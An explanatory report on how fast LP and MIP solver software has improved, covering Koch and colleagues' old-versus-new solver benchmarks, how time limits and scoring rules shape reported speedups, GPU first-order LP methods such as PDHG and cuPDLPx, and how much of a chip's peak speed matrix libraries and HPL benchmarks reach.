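Koch and colleagues ran solvers released about 20 years apart on one computer, a desktop with an Intel i7-9700K chip, so they did not have to multiply together speedups from separate steps. For each problem, they took the fastest solver from each period, which they call the "virtual best". The old group was CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2. The new group was CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, with MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LPs. Every solver ran with its default settings. The new ones could use one thread or eight, and most of the old ones could use only one.

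The LPs came mainly from Mittelmann's benchmarks and the MIPs from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. Koch and colleagues dropped problems that were too quick to time and MIPs that no new solver finished in six hours, which left 60 LPs and 339 MIPs. They then averaged only over the 56 LPs and 105 MIPs that both the old and new solvers solved within 24 hours. On these, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for LPs and about 50 times faster for MIPs, or about 12% and 22% a year over 20 years.

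To measure the hardware speedup, they ran old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the i7. A barrier solver from 2000 ran 21 times faster on the i7 on average across 33 LPs, with speedups ranging from 16 to 47. CPLEX's network simplex code, which is specialized for flow problems and had barely changed in 20 years, ran about 20 times faster on 16 problems. Koch and colleagues' slides give its average time as 1,146 seconds on the Pentium and 56 on the i7. With all the i7's cores busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, so the hardware speedup fell to about 9. Network simplex depends heavily on memory, which the cores share.

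The i7's peak speed is about 500 times the Pentium III's. The i7 can do 16 double-precision operations per cycle on each of its eight cores, or about 460 billion a second, while the Pentium III can do at most one per cycle, or 0.87 billion a second. An old program running on one core gets almost none of the gain from extra cores and wider instructions. Some of the new solvers' gains came from using eight threads, and Koch and colleagues count these as algorithmic gains.

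Including a 20-fold hardware speedup brings the total to about 180 times for LPs and 1,000 times for MIPs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites this work among its sources for a speedup of "three to six orders of magnitude" since the early 2000s. Three orders of magnitude matches the average for MIPs, but six exceeds even the largest gain on a single problem in Koch and colleagues' comparison of selected instances, which was 43,725 times.

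The average speedup of 50 covers fewer than a third of the MIPs and leaves out the ones where progress was greatest. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the i7. (One passage of the paper gives 156.) The new solvers finished 123 of those 149 in under ten minutes, and their geometric mean time on all 149 was 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues decline to calculate a speedup from this. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives about 830, but that number depends on the choice of 24 hours as the limit.

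Given enough time and memory, by contrast, the old codes could solve every LP in the test that the new ones could. But the old 32-bit programs could not use more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so they could not handle very large LPs. One LP with 29 million variables, made public in 2008, took CPLEX 139 days to solve in 2009. A decade or so later, new codes on a machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster.

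### How time limits and penalties change the answer

Benchmarks often count an unsolved problem as some multiple of the time limit, so the measured gain depends on the limit and the multiple as well as on the solvers. Suppose a new solver needs 100 seconds for a problem that an old one cannot finish. With a one-hour limit, counting the failure as one hour gives a gain of 36 times on that problem. Counting it as ten times the limit gives 360 times, and doing the same with a 24-hour limit gives 8,640 times.

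Koch and colleagues applied such rules to their own results for MIPLIB 2017 and got the following speedups:

| An unsolved problem counts as | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The choice of problems matters as much. Koch and colleagues report that an earlier CPLEX study, covering 1997 to 2002, found a mean speedup of about 12 across 758 MIPs, and of 528 across those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Part of that difference is luck, because reordering a model's constraints can change its running time a lot. Problems chosen because an old solver was slow therefore include some on which it was only unlucky.

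Narrower tests give smaller gains. In *Comparisons of Commercial MIP Solvers and an Adaptive Memory (Tabu Search) Procedure*, Hvattum, Løkketangen and Glover (2012) tested 205 problems of one type, in which every constraint is a logical condition on yes-or-no variables. They estimated that CPLEX 12.1 was about 3.5 times faster than CPLEX 6.5 on the medium-difficulty ones. For the shorter span from 6.5 to 11, they cite speedups of about 30 times from Bixby's data and 7.47 times from Lodi's. A simple heuristic found its best answers in about 4 seconds on average, compared with 229 for Gurobi, though it could not prove them optimal.

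Companies have used this freedom to their advantage. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi claimed to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, based on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems. Mittelmann, whose benchmark Gurobi had cited, writes that the company apologized on the last day of the conference. IBM and FICO, which sell CPLEX and Xpress, then asked for their results to be removed from the public tables.

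Each figure is reasonable as an answer to its own question:

| Published gain | What was compared | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 67.9 (Lodi) | CPLEX of 1991 and 2007, with failures counted as 30,000 s | How much faster is a fixed set of problems for someone who gives up after eight hours? |
| 29,530 (Bixby) | The same versions, in eleven steps | How much did releases gain on the problems that solvers of their day could finish? |
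| 50 (Koch and colleagues) | Best solvers of about 2001 and 2020, on problems both finished | How much faster are problems that people could already solve in 2001? |
| 149 of 240 (Koch and colleagues) | The same solvers, on MIPLIB 2017 | How many problems became solvable at all? |
| 1,000 (Koch and colleagues) | The 50 times a hardware speedup of 20 | How much sooner does a user with new software and a new desktop get an answer? |

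The safest estimate is that software made solving problems people could already solve 50 times faster. Bixby's 1.3 million is better read as a growth rate than as a ratio anyone could check by timing solvers.

The largest figures also include hardware gains. *MIPLIB 2010* multiplies an algorithmic speedup of 55,000 by the gain from faster machines to get about 100 million over 20 years, which implies a hardware factor of about 1,800. Mittelmann's March 2026 slides put the historic MIP speedup at a trillion without a derivation, and Mittelmann gave the same number in 2019. If software contributed a factor of 1.3 million, hardware would have to supply about 770,000. But Bixby estimates that a modern solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a modern machine, which implies a hardware factor of only about 4,300. The trillion is probably based on something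 like the growth of the largest supercomputers, which hardly any solver users have ever had.

### Narrower gains, and the record since 2020

Koch and colleagues report that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of problems than the ones before. In CPLEX 12.10, for example, an improvement to one family of cuts made solving 10% faster on the 5% of models it affected, or about half a percent faster overall, and a new kind of cut gave 2% overall (IBM, 2020). It takes about 35 improvements of 2% to double a solver's speed. Gurobi's releases still gained about as much in 2016 as in 2010, so up to then its developers were finding enough small improvements to keep up that pace.

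Faster machines would have helped much less than new algorithms did in Koch and colleagues' test. The old solvers took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a chip 12 times faster would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit, while new algorithms brought 149 within reach. Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when the paper appeared. On one of them, t1717, a run with 103,680 cores improved the best known plan but could not prove it optimal, according to Koch and colleagues' slides.

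The record since 2020 is thin because the leading companies no longer appear regularly in public tests. In Mittelmann's 2023 results on MIPLIB 2017, Gurobi solved 227 of the 240 problems within two hours, with a shifted mean time of 82 seconds, and COPT solved 212, with a mean of 126 seconds. In the rerun that Mittelmann presented in 2026, COPT solved 219, with a mean of 101 seconds. The open-source solvers changed little. HiGHS went from 159 problems to 162 and SCIP from 137 to 136, both with slightly longer mean times. The later tests used a different chip and shuffled the order of rows and columns, so the differences between the two runs don't cleanly measure software progress. COPT also could not solve MIPs before 2021, so much of its improvement is a newcomer catching up and is weak evidence of how fast the best software is improving.

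Tuning to the test set also makes the gains harder to judge. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that changes only the settings of an older version, CPLEX 12.9, without adding a new algorithm. With the new settings, CPLEX 12.9 solved 232 of the 240 problems, more than any other solver, and had the best mean time. Mittelmann shuffled the problems partly to guard against tuning. In the first shuffled test, Huawei's OptVerse took 117 seconds and COPT took 133. After Mittelmann changed the random order and reran the test with COPT 8.0.3 and OptVerse 2.0.1, OptVerse took 173 seconds and COPT took 101.

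GPUs have helped more with finding good solutions than with proving them optimal. In a 2026 test on 233 MIPLIB problems, Nvidia's cuOpt, running on an H100 GPU, found a workable solution for 225, against 227 for a composite of commercial solvers. It proved its solution optimal for only 57, against 180 for the composite. Proving optimality means working through the search tree, where each node may need different calculations, and GPUs are fastest when every core does the same thing.

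## When did linear programming solvers stop getting faster, and what restarted them?

People in the field have twice believed that software for solving linear programs (LPs) had little left to gain. They were wrong in the mid-1980s, and its fastest decade of improvement followed. The second time, progress did stall, and Bixby reports no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015. As a solver vendor, he had no commercial reason to report a plateau, so this claim is easier to believe than most of the speedups he reports.

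### Two plateaus

Contrary to what pessimists thought in the 1980s, LP solvers had obvious room to improve. Bixby cites a 1991 paper on the traveling salesman problem in which commercial codes took almost three hours on LPs with only about 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables, when they finished at all. Yet in the late 1980s, Bixby had "zero success" in finding money for research on LP computation.

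By 2004 LP software was much better, and users probably had less reason to demand faster codes. Even the solvers of 2001 could solve the same LPs as modern solvers, given enough time and memory. Solvers for mixed-integer programs (MIPs) still had plenty of room for improvement. Bixby says practitioners now consider LP a solved problem.

Progress resumed slowly. In the seven years to 2022, simplex codes became about three times faster on large models, a gain of 17% a year, compared with 66% a year between 1988 and 2004. Bixby doesn't explain what caused the improvement.

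The ninefold LP speedup that Koch and colleagues measured between 2001 and 2020 is consistent with a decade-long plateau, because their comparison includes progress on either side of it. Bixby's software factor rose 1.4-fold between 2002 and 2004, before the plateau, and simplex codes had made most of their later threefold gain by 2020. Together these give a factor of about 4. The remaining factor of about 2 could easily come from the test itself, which let the new solvers use eight threads, a big help to barrier codes, and compared the fastest of five new solvers with the fastest of only three old ones. This estimate is rough because Bixby's threefold gain applies only to simplex on large models.

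### Why GPUs were no help at first

While LP solvers were not getting faster, graphics processors (GPUs) grew into general-purpose chips with thousands of small cores. Lu and Yang (2024), in *cuPDLP.jl*, compare the Nvidia H100 GPU and 16-thread Intel CPU they used for testing. The GPU's peak speed is 26 trillion operations per second, about 100 times the CPU's 256 billion, and its memory bandwidth is about 15 times higher. Solver companies' early attempts to use GPUs failed.

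Each pivot of the simplex method starts from the corner that the previous pivot reached, so a solver can't run pivots in parallel. The work inside one pivot is also small and irregular, which makes it a poor fit for GPUs, where groups of cores have to carry out the same instruction at the same time.

The barrier method depends on factorizing large sparse matrices. Many steps in a factorization have to wait for earlier ones, and the factors can take up far more memory than the original matrix. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) measured this memory use on 383 LPs from the MIPLIB library. The average problem took up 4.9 megabytes, and a common type of factorization needed another 481 megabytes, about 100 times as much. That extra memory is harder to fit on a GPU, which typically has about a tenth of the memory of a large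 server.

Amdahl's law also limits the gains from faster factorization. Gurobi's developers found that a barrier code spends much of its time outside the factorization, on steps that are hard to run in parallel. If factorization took 60% of the time, making it ten times faster would make the whole solver only about 2.2 times faster.

### A method built from matrix-vector products

The method that finally suited GPUs was the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which researchers first developed for image processing. It is a first-order method, meaning that its steps need only matrix-vector products and never a factorization. It keeps a plan x and a price p for each constraint, and adjusts both at every step. For an LP that minimizes the cost c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, one step is

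new x = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀp))

new p = max(0, p + σ(b − A(2 × new x − x)))

A is the matrix of constraints, Aᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and τ and σ are step sizes. The first line increases any activity that is worth more than it costs at current prices and cuts back the others. The second line raises the price of any constraint the plan fails to meet, using 2 × new x − x as a guess at where the plan is heading. Lu and Yang show with a one-variable example that if the second line uses the old plan instead, the method can spiral away from the answer.

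For the haulier with 11 tonnes to move, the best plan is 2.2 large trucks, with a price of 8 per tonne. The method starts with no trucks and a price of zero, using τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. The whole load is uncovered, so the first two steps each raise the price by 0.5 × 11, to 5.5 and then 11. At a price of 11, a large truck's 5 tonnes are worth 55, which is 15 more than the truck costs, so the third step adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 large trucks, along with 0.3 small ones. After 13 steps the plan is 2.24 large trucks and no small ones, at a price of 7.86. From there the error shrinks by about 39% per step, so each further correct digit takes about five more steps, whereas the simplex method would find the exact answer in one pivot.

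Solving a real LP can take hundreds of thousands of steps, but each step takes little computation and is easy to parallelize. Every row of a matrix-vector product is a separate sum, so thousands of cores can do the same operation on different rows. The matrix never changes, so its zeros never become nonzeros. Lu and Yang's solver copies the problem to the GPU once, runs every step there, and copies the answer back once.

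Memory speed limits each PDHG step, as it does other sparse computations. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 bytes of matrix data per nonzero entry per step, for four operations, and leaves arithmetic out of its model of running time. A GPU therefore runs PDHG at about 1% of its peak speed, but it still beats a CPU because its memory is much faster. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) reports that PDHG steps on large LPs ran roughly 40 times faster on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU than on an AMD EPYC 4364P CPU.

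### Restarts and step sizes

Plain PDHG is too slow for a general-purpose solver. Lu and Yang report that it solved only 113 of 383 MIPLIB LPs to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ (about four correct digits) within 100,000 steps. PDLP, a solver that adds several improvements to PDHG, solved 371 under the same conditions. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the counts were 48 and 334. PDLP does slightly more work per step, so nearly all of this gain comes from needing fewer steps.

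One improvement is restarting. PDHG tends to circle around the answer as it approaches, so the average of the points on a loop is often much closer than any single point. PDLP computes this average and restarts from it. Lu and Yang's version restarts when the error has fallen to 20% of its value at the last restart, when it has fallen to 80% of that value and begun to rise again, or when the current run makes up 36% of all steps so far.

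Newer codes such as cuPDLPx, a GPU solver in the same family, replace the average with a pull toward a fixed anchor point. Writing z for the plan and prices together and PDHG(z) for the result of one step, the rule is

next z = (k + 1)/(k + 2) × (2 × PDHG(z) − z) + 1/(k + 2) × anchor

where k counts the steps since the last restart. The anchor's weight shrinks as the run goes on, and each restart moves the anchor to the current point. The term 2 × PDHG(z) − z makes each step twice as long, which in theory halves the number of steps.

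Step sizes matter just as much. PDLP sets τ = η/ω and σ = ηω, so η controls the overall step length and ω controls the balance between plan and prices. In the haulier's example, η is about 0.16 and ω about 3.2. Theory gives a safe value for η that is usually too cautious, so PDLP tries longer steps and shortens them if they fail a test. No rule for choosing ω is fully reliable. Lu and Yang think tuning it separately for each problem could make the method much faster.

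The first PDLP code, in 2021, ran on CPUs. To move it to a GPU, Lu and Yang had to replace the original restart test, because it relied on a sequential calculation. Their GPU version appeared in November 2023. On the largest LPs it was about 18 times faster than the CPU code it came from, and 6.6 times faster than the best setting of a more polished CPU version. The 18-fold speedup is close to the GPU's 15-fold advantage over the CPU in memory bandwidth and far below its 100-fold advantage in peak speed. Within about five months, COPT, the open-source solver HiGHS, Nvidia's cuOpt and FICO's Xpress had adopted the method. Gurobi followed with version 13.

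### What PDHG gives up

The first drawback is that the GPU code slows down much more than the barrier method when more accuracy is required. In Lu and Yang's tests on the 383 LPs, after presolve, their first-order GPU code took 7.4 seconds on average at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 22.1 seconds at 10⁻⁸. Gurobi's barrier code on the CPU took 4.7 and 5.0 seconds. The tighter tolerance tripled the first-order method's time and added 8% to the barrier method's.

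A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can also be looser than it sounds. Lu and Yang's stopping rule compares the combined shortfall across all constraints with the combined size of their right-hand sides, both measured as the square root of a sum of squares. For a haulier with one 11-tonne order, it allows a shortfall of 1.2 kilograms. For a company with a million such orders, it allows 1.1 tonnes, which could all fall on one order and leave it a tenth short. At 10⁻⁸, the limit for the same company is 110 grams.

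The second drawback of PDHG appears in crossover, the step that produces the corner solution MIP solvers need. In *Using GPUs to Solve LPs vs. MIPs*, a Gurobi blog post, Touretzky, Luce and colleagues write that crossover usually takes longer after PDHG because it starts from a less accurate answer. They say most of today's LPs and MIPs still run faster with simplex or barrier. They also advise against using PDHG for the LPs inside the search tree, where simplex can start from the previous node's answer. Gurobi sells all three methods, so it has little reason to play down PDHG.

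### Mittelmann's 2026 results

Mittelmann's slides of March 2026 give shifted geometric mean times, in seconds, for CPU and GPU codes on the same 65 LPs, 16 of which he keeps hidden from developers. The test requires an accurate solution but not one at a corner of the feasible region, so it leaves out crossover, which favors PDHG.

| Code | CPU | H100 GPU | B200 GPU (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | 25.3 (65 solved) | 21.2 (64) | 15.1 (64) |
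| cuOpt | not listed | 22.4 (62) | 18.0 (61) |
| cuPDLPx | not listed | 41.1 (61) | 26.3 (58) |
| HPR-LP | not listed | 64.3 (59) | 39.3 (54) |
| PDLP | 421 (50) | not listed | not listed |

On a CPU, PDLP is about 17 times slower than COPT. On an H100 GPU, its descendant cuPDLPx is ten times faster than PDLP and 1.6 times slower than COPT on the CPU. Some of that tenfold gain comes from the anchor rule and other improvements to the method rather than the GPU.

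The winning margins are small. On the H100, COPT's GPU run was 1.2 times faster than its CPU run, and on the B200 it was 1.7 times faster. Mittelmann doesn't say which algorithm the GPU run used, and cuOpt can run PDHG alongside a barrier code. The two codes in the table that use only first-order methods on a GPU, cuPDLPx and HPR-LP, were both slower on average than COPT on an ordinary Intel CPU. The comparison also doesn't account for price, and Lu and Yang acknowledge that an H100 costs far more than the CPUs they tested against it.

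### Very large problems

GPU codes matter most on problems that are too big for a factorization. Mittelmann also ran four GPU codes on 12 LPs with between 6 million and 250 million variables, the largest with about a billion nonzero entries. Together they solved 11 of the 12, with best times between 114 and 2,486 seconds, but no code was reliable across the set. COPT, the fastest on the 65 smaller problems, solved only five of the 12, while cuPDLPx solved eight. Mittelmann gives no CPU times for these LPs, so the exact speedup over CPUs is unknown.

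Li and colleagues tested their first-order solver, D-PDLP, on the LP with 29 million variables that took newer CPU codes 16.5 hours on 88 cores. D-PDLP took 812 seconds on one H100 and 205 seconds on eight, which is 73 and 290 times faster, though the eight-GPU run used a faster version of the code. Part of the speedup comes from doing an easier task, because D-PDLP stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and did not compute a corner.

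Extra GPUs make the solver much faster only on large problems. D-PDLP splits the matrix into a grid of blocks across several GPUs, which add up their partial results after each matrix-vector product. On an LP with 690 million nonzero entries, eight GPUs were 6.2 times faster than one. On 49 public LPs from Mittelmann's collection, eight GPUs took 19.2 seconds on average and one took 21.3, because exchanging results used up much of the time saved by splitting the work.

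### Why two 2026 papers disagree

Two groups tested solvers on those same 49 LPs and reached opposite conclusions about whether CPU or GPU solvers were faster. Li and colleagues found that COPT's simplex and barrier codes on a CPU were still the fastest at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 1.8 times faster than D-PDLP and 2.1 times faster than cuPDLPx. Li did this work as an intern at Cardinal Operations, which makes COPT, though the result is also unfavorable to Li's own solver. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming*, Baicev, Park and colleagues (2026) introduce another first-order GPU solver, OSQP-LF, which they found was about four times faster than Gurobi's barrier code on up to 32 CPU cores and about as fast as cuPDLPx.

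The two papers report nearly the same times for the GPU codes but very different times for the CPU codes. On one H100, cuPDLPx averaged 21 seconds in the first paper and 17 in the second. For the CPU codes, Li and colleagues' ratios imply about 10 seconds for COPT, while Baicev and colleagues measured 73 for Gurobi. A real sevenfold gap between the two solvers is unlikely, because Gurobi was only 11% slower than COPT in Mittelmann's 2023 test, which also did not require a corner solution.

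Presolve explains a good part of the gap. Baicev and colleagues turned off Gurobi's presolve for their main comparison. When they presolved the problems first, Gurobi's time fell from 73 to 30 seconds and cuPDLPx's from 17 to 9. Li and colleagues don't say whether COPT used presolve. If it did, their times of 10 seconds for COPT and 21 for cuPDLPx probably overstate COPT's lead, because presolve would have sped up cuPDLPx too.

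The scoring rules account for some of the rest. Baicev and colleagues count an unsolved problem as taking five hours, and Gurobi without presolve failed on seven of the 49 problems. Li and colleagues count a failure as one hour. Baicev and colleagues also rerun Gurobi with tighter settings whenever its answer fails their accuracy check and report only the last run, which can make Gurobi look slower. The two papers also used different CPUs, although both used H100 GPUs.

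Tolerance matters as much as presolve. The table gives Baicev and colleagues' average times in seconds on the 49 LPs.

| | Gurobi barrier (CPU) | Fastest first-order code (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴, no presolve | 72.6 | 16.8 |
| 10⁻⁴, presolved | 30.4 | 7.0 |
| 10⁻⁸, no presolve | 141.0 | 57.3 |
| 10⁻⁸, presolved | 33.0 | 27.6 |

With presolve and a tight tolerance, which is closest to the way many companies use a solver, the GPU's lead shrinks to a factor of 1.2. The lead is larger on big problems. On the 11 largest of the 49, after presolve, HPR-LP took 9.8 seconds at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and Gurobi took 116 seconds. At 10⁻⁸, HPR-LP took 73 seconds and Gurobi took 141. Baicev and colleagues disabled crossover in all of these runs, so the table can't show which approach is faster for someone who needs a corner.

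OSQP-LF also shows that doing more arithmetic per second doesn't always speed up a solver by the same factor. PDHG leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle, so OSQP-LF runs up to 16 variants of the method at once, with different step-size rules, and stops when one finishes. The GPU reads the matrix from memory once for all the variants. On small LPs, a step with 16 variants takes only about 1.8 times as long as a step with one, so the GPU does about nine times as much arithmetic per second. But the speedup on small MIPLIB problems was 1.8 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 1.3 at 10⁻⁸, because most of the extra arithmetic goes into variants that don't finish first. Most of the 49 larger LPs left no room for a second variant.

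### An algorithm that fits the chip

Neither GPUs nor the PDHG algorithm sped up LP much on its own. PDLP, an implementation of PDHG, is about 17 times slower than COPT when run on a CPU. The barrier method on a GPU has also disappointed so far. On the 49 LPs without presolve, Baicev and colleagues measured 136 seconds for Clarabel, a barrier solver running on an H100, and 73 seconds for Gurobi's barrier code on the CPU. Only PDHG on a GPU could match the best CPU codes on medium problems and beat them on very large ones.

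The usual split of progress into hardware and algorithms misses a gain like this. The old program would have run only a little faster on the newer machine, and the new method would have run slower than the old one on the old machine. The plateau from 2004 to 2015 was therefore good evidence that simplex and barrier codes on CPUs had little left to gain at the time, but much weaker evidence about what a different method could do on a chip with 15 times the memory bandwidth.

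## How much of a chip's peak speed does linear algebra software reach?

First-order LP solvers run at about 1% of a GPU's peak speed, because memory can't supply their sparse matrices any faster. The best routines for multiplying two dense matrices, which programmers have retuned for each new chip for decades, run at about 90% of peak. Most other programs fall somewhere in between.

### Why three plain loops are slow

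The schoolbook method multiplies matrices with three nested loops. The innermost loop computes one entry of the answer by multiplying each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second and adding up the products. Chen's version of these loops in C ran on one core of an 18-core machine and reached about 0.26% of that core's peak speed.

Part of the loss comes from how the plain loop does arithmetic. Each core can do 16 operations per cycle, because it has two arithmetic units that can each multiply and add four numbers at once. The plain loop multiplies one pair of numbers at a time and adds each product to the same running total. An addition takes three cycles on this chip, and the next one can't start until it finishes, so the loop does at most two operations every three cycles, or 4% of peak, even when all the data are already in the cache.

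Most of the data are not in the cache, and memory sends them in 64-byte lines of eight numbers each. C stores a matrix row by row, so a loop that moves down a column uses only one number from each line. By the time the loop reaches the next column, the cache has usually discarded those lines, and memory has to send them again. Waiting for memory probably explains most of the drop from 4% to 0.26%, and Chen's basic compiler settings for this version explain some of it.

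### Blocking for the cache

A program can avoid most of this waiting by cutting the first matrix into blocks that fit in the cache and finishing all the work on one block before it fetches the next. Suppose a block has b rows and b columns, and the second matrix has n columns. Multiplying the block by the matching b rows of the second matrix takes 2b²n operations. The program loads the block once (b² numbers), loads the b rows (bn numbers), and loads and stores b rows of the answer (2bn numbers). When n is much larger than b,

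operations per number moved ≈ 2b²n ÷ 3bn = 2b/3

Multiplying two dense b-by-b blocks of 8-byte numbers takes b/12 operations per byte of data, so the ratio grows with the block size. A sparse matrix-vector product uses each stored matrix entry only once, so a larger matrix increases the operations and the bytes in the same proportion.

| Computation | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Dense product, block size 1 (no reuse) | 0.08 |
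| Dense product, block size 16 | 1.3 |
| Dense product, block size 256 | 21 |
| Sparse matrix-vector product, any size | about 0.17 |

The Opteron X2 server needs about 1.2 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, according to the roofline formula. Blocks of 16 × 16 are large enough for that, and blocks of 256 × 256 need only about 5% of the memory bandwidth.

Cache size limits how much blocking can reduce data movement. Smith, Lowery and colleagues proved in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2016) that multiplying two n×n matrices by the schoolbook method must move at least about 2n³/√M numbers between cache and memory, where M is how many numbers the cache holds. Since the method does 2n³ operations, it can do at most about √M operations per number moved, and doubling that limit takes a cache four times as large. A 1-megabyte cache holds 131,072 64-bit numbers, which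 gives a limit of about 362 operations per number moved.

### Packing and hand-written kernels

*Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication* (Goto and van de Geijn, 2008) explains the design behind GotoBLAS, then one of the fastest matrix libraries. According to UT Austin's course text on the subject, current high-performance libraries invariably build on that paper. For an Opteron chip with a 1-megabyte cache, Goto and van de Geijn used 384 × 256 blocks, which give 192 operations per number moved, more than half the theoretical limit.

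Besides cache size, software is constrained by the TLB, a short table the chip keeps of where recently used pages of memory are. When a program uses a page that isn't in the table, the processor stops until it has looked up the address. Requesting data early can avoid the delay from an ordinary cache miss, but not from a TLB miss. On a Pentium 4 of the time, the table covered about 256 kilobytes of memory, while the cache held 2 megabytes.

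Packing copies a block of a matrix into one continuous stretch of memory, which reduces the number of memory pages the program touches. In a matrix with 2,000 rows stored column by column, each column fills almost four pages of 4 kilobytes, so a 256 × 256 block touches at least one page per column, or 256 in total. After packing, the block fills only 128 pages. The copying takes time, but each copied number is then used in hundreds or thousands of operations.

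The innermost part of the program, the kernel, determines how efficiently the program uses the arithmetic units. GotoBLAS typically keeps a 4 × 4 piece of the answer in the processor's registers, its fastest storage, and updates all 16 totals in turn so that no addition has to wait for the one before it. With blocks 256 columns wide, the kernel does 8,192 operations before it writes those 16 numbers back to memory. Goto and van de Geijn wrote the kernel in assembly language for every chip but left the packing code to the compiler.

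Each chip also needed its own block sizes. The best block was 384 × 256 on the Opteron, 696 × 192 on a 64-bit Pentium 4 and 128 × 1,024 on the Itanium 2. On the Pentium 4, the kernel ran fastest with its inner loop written out in full, which limited the block's width because that code had to fit in the instruction cache.

BLIS, a later library from the same research group, has less code that needs hand-tuning. *Anatomy of High-Performance Many-Threaded Matrix Multiplication* (Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues, 2014) describes how BLIS splits the old kernel into two more loops around a much smaller kernel, which is the main part a developer has to rewrite for a new chip. In a test on IBM's POWER9 chip without hand-tuning (fx.srht.site, 2022), BLIS with a small kernel in ordinary C reached about 77% of the speed of OpenBLAS, a tuned open-source library, and 58% of the speed of ESSL, IBM's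 own library. This implies that ESSL was about a third faster than OpenBLAS, so even tuned libraries can leave a good deal of speed unused.

Linear algebra software also needs a large enough problem to run near a chip's peak speed. That is probably part of why Intel's library stayed near 40% of peak in Chen's test, where the matrix multiplication took less than half a second and gave each of the 18 cores little to do.

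### LINPACK, LAPACK and the GPU libraries

Most dense linear algebra involves more than a single matrix product. Solving n equations by elimination takes about 2n³/3 operations, and the libraries that do this have used roughly that many since the 1970s. The main change has been in the order of the operations.

LINPACK, a Fortran library that Jack Dongarra and three colleagues released in 1979, worked by adding multiples of one column to another. This method does 0.08 operations per byte (block size 1 in the table above). Vector supercomputers of the time had memory fast enough for this. Later chips relied on caches, and main memory limited LINPACK's speed on those chips.

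LAPACK replaced LINPACK in 1992. It eliminates unknowns in panels of b columns, and after each panel it updates the rest of the matrix with one large matrix product. For n equations, about 1.5b/n of the operations are outside these products, or 1.5% for 10,000 equations and panels of 100 columns. LAPACK calls the chip's tuned library for the products through a standard interface called BLAS.

Even a small share of slow operations can noticeably reduce the speed of the whole solve, as Amdahl's law predicts. If the matrix products run at 90% of peak and the remaining 1.5% of operations run at 5%, the whole solve runs at 72%. With 100,000 equations, the slow share falls to 0.15% and the solve reaches 88%. Operators of supercomputers therefore run their benchmarks on enormous matrices.

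New hardware has forced several more rewrites. ScaLAPACK was written for machines whose processors have separate memories, PLASMA for chips with many cores, MAGMA for GPUs, and SLATE for supercomputers with GPUs in every node. Schardl had to do a smaller rewrite to recover the utilization that Chen's code lost on a newer server. The best method can also change with the machine. Smith and van de Geijn (2019), in *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, tested computers with less memory bandwidth and found that other ways of ordering the multiplication could beat Goto's.

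Some programs are never rewritten for new hardware. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon write in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that large parts of scientific software are "effectively frozen on older models of the machine". Such programs could run much faster, but that is because hardware has changed since they were written.

### HPL: a dense solve on a whole machine

The High Performance Linpack benchmark (HPL) times a supercomputer as it solves one huge dense system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The HPCG benchmark uses a sparse system instead. TOP500, a project that ranks the 500 fastest machines twice a year, gives each machine's HPL speed and peak speed in its June 2026 list. TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten had not changed since June. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives speeds on HPCG. The shares below are each speed divided by the machine's peak.

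| Machine | Main processors | HPL, share of peak | HPCG, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | CPUs | 80.4% | 0.80% |
| El Capitan (US) | AMD MI300A | 64.1% | 0.62% |
| Frontier (US) | AMD GPUs | 65.8% | 0.68% |
| Aurora (US) | Intel GPUs | 51.1% | 0.28% |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | Nvidia GPUs | 81.5% | no result |
| HPC7 (Italy) | AMD MI300A | 66.4% | 0.69% |
| Eagle (US) | Nvidia GPUs | 66.3% | not in HPCG top ten |
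| HPC6 (Italy) | AMD GPUs | 78.7% | not in HPCG top ten |
| Fugaku (Japan) | CPUs | 82.3% | 2.98% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | Nvidia GPUs | 75.7% | 0.64% |

Some of the differences in the HPL column come from how operators calculate peak speed. Frontier and HPC6 use the same AMD chips on the same HPE platform, yet HPC6 reaches a much larger share of its listed peak. Frontier solves at 149 billion operations per second per core and HPC6 at 152 billion, a gap of only 2%, but their listed peaks are 227 billion and 193 billion per core. TOP500 warns that its peak figures use the advertised clock speed, which can differ from the speed at which the chips run. Differences of ten or fifteen percentage points between machines are therefore weak evidence about their software.

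Earlier No. 1 machines show how the shares have moved since the list began in 1993.

| Machine | First year at No. 1 | HPL, share of peak | HPCG, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | 1993 | 46% | none |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 88% | none |
| K computer | 2011 | 93% | 5.3% |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 74% | 0.4% |
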